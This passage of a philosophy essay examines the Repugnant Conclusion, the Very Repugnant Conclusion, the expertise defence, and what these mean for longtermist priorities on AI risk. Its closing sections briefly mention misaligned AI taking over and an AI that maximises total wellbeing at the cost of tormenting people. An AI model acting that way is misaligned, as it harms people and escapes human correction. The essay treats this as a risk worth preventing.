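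Cowie probably goes too far in saying that we don't know what life in Z is like. It may be impossible to say how far above neutral an affluent Dane's life is, but we can describe a beep-life without measuring anything: it contains one pleasant moment and nothing else that is good or bad. Someone can find it repugnant that enough of these lives would be better than ten billion excellent ones without knowing how either kind compares with their own. Cowie's doubts are a stronger objection to claims about ordinary lives, on which both Ryberg and Holtug depend.

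### Large numbers

Broome, Huemer and Tännsjö all argue that the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't reflect the size of Z's population, because nobody can grasp such large numbers. This would be a reason to distrust the intuition even if Ryberg were wrong about the quality of the lives in Z.

Parfit agreed that people sometimes make mistakes of this kind, such as underestimating what natural selection can achieve over millions of years, but he denied that this explains the reaction to Z. He argued that most of us believe that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good lives, and that we can understand this belief without being able to imagine any particular number.

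Parfit is right that we can understand the Repugnant Conclusion, but that doesn't make our intuition against it reliable. He compares the total happiness in Z to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that each contain one drop. Someone could understand and even be convinced by the claim that no number of these bottles holds more milk than a full tanker, and still be wrong. Parfit would say that the value of lives doesn't add up like milk. That may be so, but this claim needs its own defence, and the intuition can't provide one if it comes from a failure to appreciate large numbers.

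Tännsjö suggests spreading Z out over time. In his version of A, ten billion happy people use up the Earth's resources and are the last generation. In Z, people conserve those resources and live poorer but worthwhile lives for millions of years. The preference for A may well disappear. But many people would be dismayed by the end of humanity whatever the totals were, so a change in their preference doesn't show that they have come to appreciate the numbers.

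He also warns against comparing the worlds by asking which one we would rather live in. Anyone would rather live in A, but that doesn't make A the better world. Someone who insists on choosing this way should remember that they would be far more likely to exist if Z came about.

### Are philosophers' intuitions any better?

Most people who have published their reactions to the Repugnant Conclusion are philosophers, and many of them find it repugnant. Their reactions would be stronger evidence against the conclusion if philosophical training made moral intuitions more reliable. Ryberg questioned the claim that it does, known as the expertise defence, in "Moral Intuitions and the Expertise Defence" (2013).

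One of Ryberg's arguments compares experts with beginners. A beginner shown a difficult chess position will have only a vague idea of the right move, or none, because experts get their intuitions from years of play. But people with no philosophical training have immediate and strong intuitions about difficult moral cases, so philosophers' intuitions don't seem to come from any experience that other people lack.

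Ryberg's other argument is about feedback. A chess player finds out that a move was bad by losing, and a mathematician can check a proof. Philosophers get no such feedback when they reject a theory because it has a counterintuitive implication, since often the intuition was the reason for rejecting the theory and there is nothing independent to check it against.

Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, replies that Ryberg chose convenient examples. Ordinary people readily diagnose illnesses, predict how objects will move and decide whether a defendant is guilty, yet there are real experts in medicine, physics and law. Rini also argues that philosophers get feedback by testing how well an intuition fits with other intuitions and with general principles. We check perceptions against other perceptions in much the same way, and we still think that piano tuners hear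 better than the rest of us. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, also argues that philosophers get enough feedback on their intuitions, and that their experience plausibly affects those intuitions.

The reply to the comparison with beginners is convincing. The reply about feedback is weaker, because a doctor whose patients keep dying has evidence of a mistake that doesn't come from other doctors' opinions. Rini answers that even such observations may depend on medical theory, but they depend on it much less than one moral intuition depends on others. Checking intuitions against each other can expose an odd one, but is unlikely to expose a mistake that everyone shares, such as imagining life in Z as far worse than it would be.

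Experiments test the expertise defence more directly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics moral puzzles in different wordings and orders. These irrelevant changes affected the philosophers' judgements at least as much as the other academics', and making people wait before they answered didn't reduce the effect.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested a wider range of effects in a preregistered experiment. They randomly assigned moral philosophers and laypeople to a positive or a negative wording of the same five scenarios. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated whether Carl should make a noise that will result in the five swimmers being saved, and others rated whether he should make a noise that will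 result in the fisherman being killed.

Across the five scenarios, the wording significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Philosophers were significantly affected in only one individual scenario, a version of a well-known puzzle about a disease outbreak in which people respond differently to the same outcome when it is described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. The shark wording influenced laypeople but not philosophers, which might be a real advantage of training. However, Wiegmann said afterwards that the shark result would no longer be significant after correcting for having tested several effects.

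Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, reviews these and other studies and concludes that this kind of expertise is "largely a myth". In one study he describes, expert ethicists judged whether to push someone in front of a train to save several others. First seeing the choice with four extra options made a highly significant difference to their answers, but not to laypeople's.

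No one in these experiments was asked to compare A with Z, so the results can't show that the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is mistaken. They do suggest that philosophers' reactions to it deserve little more weight than other people's. This helps Ryberg only a little, because defenders of the conclusion also rely on philosophers' intuitions when they reject average and critical-level views for their counterintuitive implications. To discount the intuition against Z but keep the intuitions against those views, Ryberg needs a reason that applies to Z in particular, such as his claim that people misjudge what it would be like to live in Z.

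## What acceptance means for the total view and for AI risk

If Ryberg is right, the best-known objection to the total view fails, though the view could still be false. Prioritarianism also implies the Repugnant Conclusion, so someone who accepts the conclusion has to choose between these theories on other grounds. The total view also has a more disturbing implication, and Ryberg's account of ordinary lives does little to make it easier to accept.

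### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, names Ryberg among the few theorists who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. He then describes what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which he thinks is much harder to accept. This is the claim that, for any population of people with excellent lives and any number of people with terrible lives, it would be better to have the people with terrible lives, plus enough people whose lives are barely worth living, than the people with excellent lives.

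Ten billion people at 100 units each have a total of one trillion. A billion people in torment, at −1,000 each, have a total of minus one trillion. Adding slightly more than two trillion people at 1 unit each to those in torment gives a population with a higher total than the first. The total view ranks this combined population as better, and would do so however many people were in torment and however much they suffered, as long as there were enough people at 1 unit.

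Ryberg can reply that the other people in the population have lives like ours, but he can't say this of the tormented. The population then looks rather like the present world on a larger scale, with affluent people slightly above neutral and others suffering terribly. Someone who is glad that our world exists may therefore find the Very Repugnant Conclusion less shocking. But they could still deny that a larger version of our world would be better than a world in which everyone has an excellent life and nobody suffers.

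Arrhenius suggests that a person might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion because they give suffering more weight than happiness. A fixed extra weight isn't enough to avoid the second conclusion. If each unit of suffering counts ten times, the billion people in torment contribute minus ten trillion, and slightly more than eleven trillion people at 1 unit make up for it. To avoid it, a person has to hold that no number of barely worthwhile lives can make up for some amounts of suffering. This lexical view about bad things faces the same problem with gradual change as the appeal to higher goods.

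Giving suffering extra weight also creates a problem for Ryberg. His version of Z is more familiar than Parfit's, but it contains far more suffering. Parfit's life of muzak and potatoes has nothing bad in it, while the invented office day contains 10 units of good and 9 of bad. If bad experiences count for even a fifth more than good ones, within a life as well as between lives, the office day comes to −0.8.

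### Theorems that don't assume the conclusion is false

Huemer and Tännsjö reach the Repugnant Conclusion through benign addition. If they accept one more kind of trade-off, the same reasoning can also lead them to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius proved a similar result in 2003. The worlds below illustrate it, starting from Huemer's numbers.

| World | People and welfare levels | Total |
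|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| 2 | 100 million at 3 | 300 million |
| 3 | 99 million at 100, 1 million at −1,000 | 8.9 billion |
| 4 | 99 million at 101, 1 million at −999, 9.9 billion at 1 | 18.9 billion |
| 5 | 1 million at −999, about 10 billion at 3 | 29 billion |

World 2 is better than World 1 by Huemer's original argument. In World 3, a million of World 2's people fall into torment while the other 99 million rise in welfare from 3 to 100. World 4 is a benign addition, since everyone in World 3 gains a unit of welfare and the newcomers have lives worth living. World 5 equalizes welfare among everyone except the people in torment, as Huemer did in his last step. If "better than" is transitive, World 5 is better than World 1, although it replaces a million excellent lives with a million terrible ones and ten billion that are barely worth living.

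One can break the step from World 2 to World 3, the obvious one to resist, into many small losses, each paired with a rise from very low to very high welfare for many other people. Anyone who accepts each of these exchanges has to accept them all together. If 99 million people are too few to make up for the torment, World 2 can start with more.

Some people reject benign addition because they think that adding worthwhile lives can make an outcome worse. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem doesn't use it. He proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of these conditions:

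- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: if enough people rise from very low to very high welfare, this can make up for one person becoming slightly worse off.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss for one person can be worthwhile if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
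- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number that are barely worth living.

None of these conditions directly rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view satisfies the first four but violates Weak Quality Addition, while average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is therefore not enough to escape the impossibility theorems.

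A defender of the total view could reject Weak Quality Addition by appealing again to our poor grasp of large numbers. That reply is as strong here as it was against the intuition about Z, but Ryberg's claim about ordinary lives adds almost nothing to it.

### The Utilitas statement and its critics

In April 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*, titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al. 2021). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive. They also agreed that the fact that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. Tännsjö, Broome and Ng signed the statement, but Ryberg and Arrhenius did not.

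The signatories agreed on less than Ryberg claims. They held that implying the Repugnant Conclusion isn't enough to rule out a theory, though it could still count against it. They took no position on whether the conclusion is true or whether avoiding it is desirable. They also disagreed about their reasons. They list the possibility that lives in the usual examples of Z are "not much worse than our lives", which is close to Ryberg's view, though they don't cite him.

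They also argue that rival theories have similar implications when we add people to an existing population. Suppose a trillion beings have already lived, with an average welfare of −10. Adding ten billion people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, but adding a hundred trillion people at 1 raises it to about 0.9. On the average view, adding the vast number of barely worthwhile lives is therefore better. This is a good reply to anyone who adopts the average view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but it works only when the existing population is badly enough off.

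Some signatories also point out that Z may be too large ever to exist, so theories that disagree about it could still agree about every choice we actually face. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, likewise play down the problem, first for policy and then for theories of value. These points are more reassuring for near-term policy decisions than for longtermists, whose arguments depend on populations far larger than any that has existed.

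The statement shows that respected people with very different theories don't think a theory is refuted because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. It doesn't show how opinion in the field divides, because nobody surveyed those who would have refused to sign. It also only briefly summarises arguments already made elsewhere.

Simon Knutsson (2024), in *Answers in population ethics were published long ago*, doesn't mention the *Utilitas* statement but disagrees with much of the thinking behind it. He also thinks the Repugnant Conclusion gets too much attention, because he considers it a weak objection to the total view compared with the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He complains that popular books by longtermists, such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, discuss the Repugnant Conclusion but leave out the very repugnant one. Ord and MacAskill both signed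 the statement.

Knutsson himself thinks that positive welfare doesn't exist and that the best possible population is an empty one. The impossibility theorems don't trouble him, because he rejects at least one condition in each. He denies General Non-Extreme Priority, for example, since he thinks that no increase in other people's happiness can make up for making a miserable person more miserable. Few people will agree that an empty world is better than a wonderful one in which somebody occasionally has a headache. But his complaint about the missing objection doesn't depend on that view, and it also applies to Ryberg's defence, since someone who accepts Z has not yet considered the total view's hardest case.

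### From future lives to AI

Ryberg's work on AI is about its use in criminal courts. Other writers have connected the total view with the risk that AI will end human history.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the underlying argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If humanity settles other star systems, the number of future lives could be enormous, especially if some minds run on computers. A total utilitarian should then care much more about whether this future happens than about how soon. By Bostrom's estimate, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying settlement by more than ten million years.

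In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. They discuss AI both as a possible cause of human extinction and as a technology that could lock in a civilisation's values for a very long time. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century.

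The argument for giving priority to AI risk has roughly these premises:

1. Adding people with lives worth living makes the future better, and this value keeps adding up however many people there are.
2. If humanity survives, a vast number of people will live, and their lives will on average be worth living.
3. AI is a large part of the risk that humanity won't survive.
4. People can now do something useful to reduce that risk.
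5. When enough is at stake, we should be guided by small changes in probability.

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion supports only the claim that the value of extra lives keeps adding up. The size and quality of the future population, the danger from AI and our ability to reduce it are all empirical questions. How to act on small probabilities is a question about rational choice, and someone could accept that Z is better than A and still refuse to stake everything on a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing Z about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes the related empirical point that doubts about the main arguments for existential risk from AI may weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

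The case for preventing extinction also doesn't need the Repugnant Conclusion if future lives will be excellent. On a critical-level view with the level at 5, a future life at 50 units contributes 45, so losing trillions of such lives would be a disaster. But a life at 2 units contributes −3, so if future lives are at that level, extinction would be an improvement on this view. On the total view, these lives are good. So if future people live as affluent people do now, and Ryberg is right that such lives are barely worth living, the case for saving their future depends on accepting something very like the Repugnant Conclusion.

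Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) criticises longtermism for taking the Repugnant Conclusion "to its logical limit" by making it our main goal to have as many descendants as possible, provided that total utility goes up. This fairly describes what the total view values, but many longtermists work to prevent catastrophes rather than to increase the birth rate. People who reject the total view can also want to prevent catastrophes.

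One reason is that eight billion people are alive now. A one-percentage-point reduction in the chance that AI kills everyone would save 80 million of them in expectation, without counting any future lives. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also says that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. This is enough to make AI risk a serious priority if the risk is substantial and we can reduce it without giving up too much. It doesn't support Bostrom's much stronger claim that a tiny reduction in risk is worth almost any delay.

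*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies an earlier theorem by Arrhenius to the choice of goals for AI systems, and lists the Repugnant Conclusion as a difficulty for the goal of maximising total wellbeing. Accepting the conclusion would remove that difficulty. But an AI that maximised total wellbeing would also bring about the torment of a billion people if enough barely worthwhile lives came with it, so there would still be a strong reason not to build one.

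### Survival and the quality of the future

Ryberg's second premise is that ordinary affluent lives are only slightly above neutral. If that is true and future lives are similar, saving the future is worth less than longtermists tend to assume, and improving it is worth more. Ryberg has not drawn this inference himself.

Suppose ten trillion people will live if humanity survives. Each has 2 units of welfare in the second column below, as Ryberg's premise might suggest, and 50 in the third.

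| Change | Future lives at 2 | Future lives at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut extinction risk by one percentage point | gain of 200 billion | gain of 5 trillion |
| Raise by one percentage point the chance that lives average 50, given survival | gain of 4.8 trillion | no such gain |
| Every life is 3 units worse | total falls from 20 trillion to −10 trillion | total falls from 500 trillion to 470 trillion |

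If future lives are at welfare level 2, a one percentage point increase in the chance of a much better future, with lives at 50, is worth 24 times as much as a one percentage point reduction in extinction risk. A fall of 3 units per life would hardly matter at 50, but at 2 it would make the whole future bad, so on the total view reducing extinction risk would do harm.

Ryberg's premise lowers the value of present lives as well. If each life is worth 2 units, the 80 million people saved in expectation would have at most 160 million units between them. The future is still 1,250 times larger, as it would be at any other level of welfare, so the premise doesn't favour the present over the future. Welfare alone didn't seem to explain what is bad about an early death, and most people will likewise think that killing 80 million people is wrong for reasons these sums leave out.

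MacAskill reaches a similar result without assuming that ordinary lives are close to neutral. Let S be the chance that we avoid a catastrophe that leaves the future with roughly no value, and let F be the value of the future if we avoid it, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve. Making survival certain adds (1 − S) × F, while making the future as good as possible adds S × (1 − F). MacAskill's illustrative figures are 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F, which he says are close to his own views. Certain survival then adds 0.02, and a perfect future adds 0.72, which is 36 times as much. If average welfare is 50 in the best feasible future and 2 in the one we should expect, with the same number of people in both, F is 0.04 and the ratio rises to 96.

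These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks improving the future is probably harder than preventing a catastrophe, so he claims only that the two are of similar priority. He adds that a world that needs saving from extinction is likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so its future may be worse than average. That lowers the value of saving it, and lowers it more if its people would otherwise have been only 2 units above neutral.

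The level of 2 is also an assumption about the future, whereas Ryberg's argument is about the present. People with better medicine, less tedious work and no commute might live far above neutral even if today's office worker doesn't. In that case, his premise would suggest that there is much room for improvement, and the third column could be the right one.

On the total view, adding lives worth living can improve the future, as can raising the quality of lives. A future of 250 trillion lives at welfare level 2 is exactly as good as one of ten trillion lives at level 50. Longtermists who accept the Repugnant Conclusion therefore have to ask which of the two futures is easier to bring about, whereas if they rejected it they could say they should aim for the better lives.

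Giving extra weight to suffering could make the total negative. In draft work that takes moral uncertainty into account, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. He still suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. But if his weights apply within a life, the invented office day comes to −26 at a weight of four. On the total view adjusted in this way, a future full of such days would be terrible, and there would be no reason to preserve it. Ryberg's premise, combined with a heavy weight on suffering, could therefore undermine the longtermist case for survival.

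None of this makes AI less important, because AI affects quality as well as survival. MacAskill counts a takeover by misaligned AI as a threat to survival. He also lists promising ways to improve the future, including giving advanced AI good values as well as making it open to correction, preventing a few people from gaining too much power, and making good decisions about the rights of digital beings. If most of the ten trillion future lives are digital and can go well or badly, those decisions could determine whether their average welfare is 2, 50 or −1.
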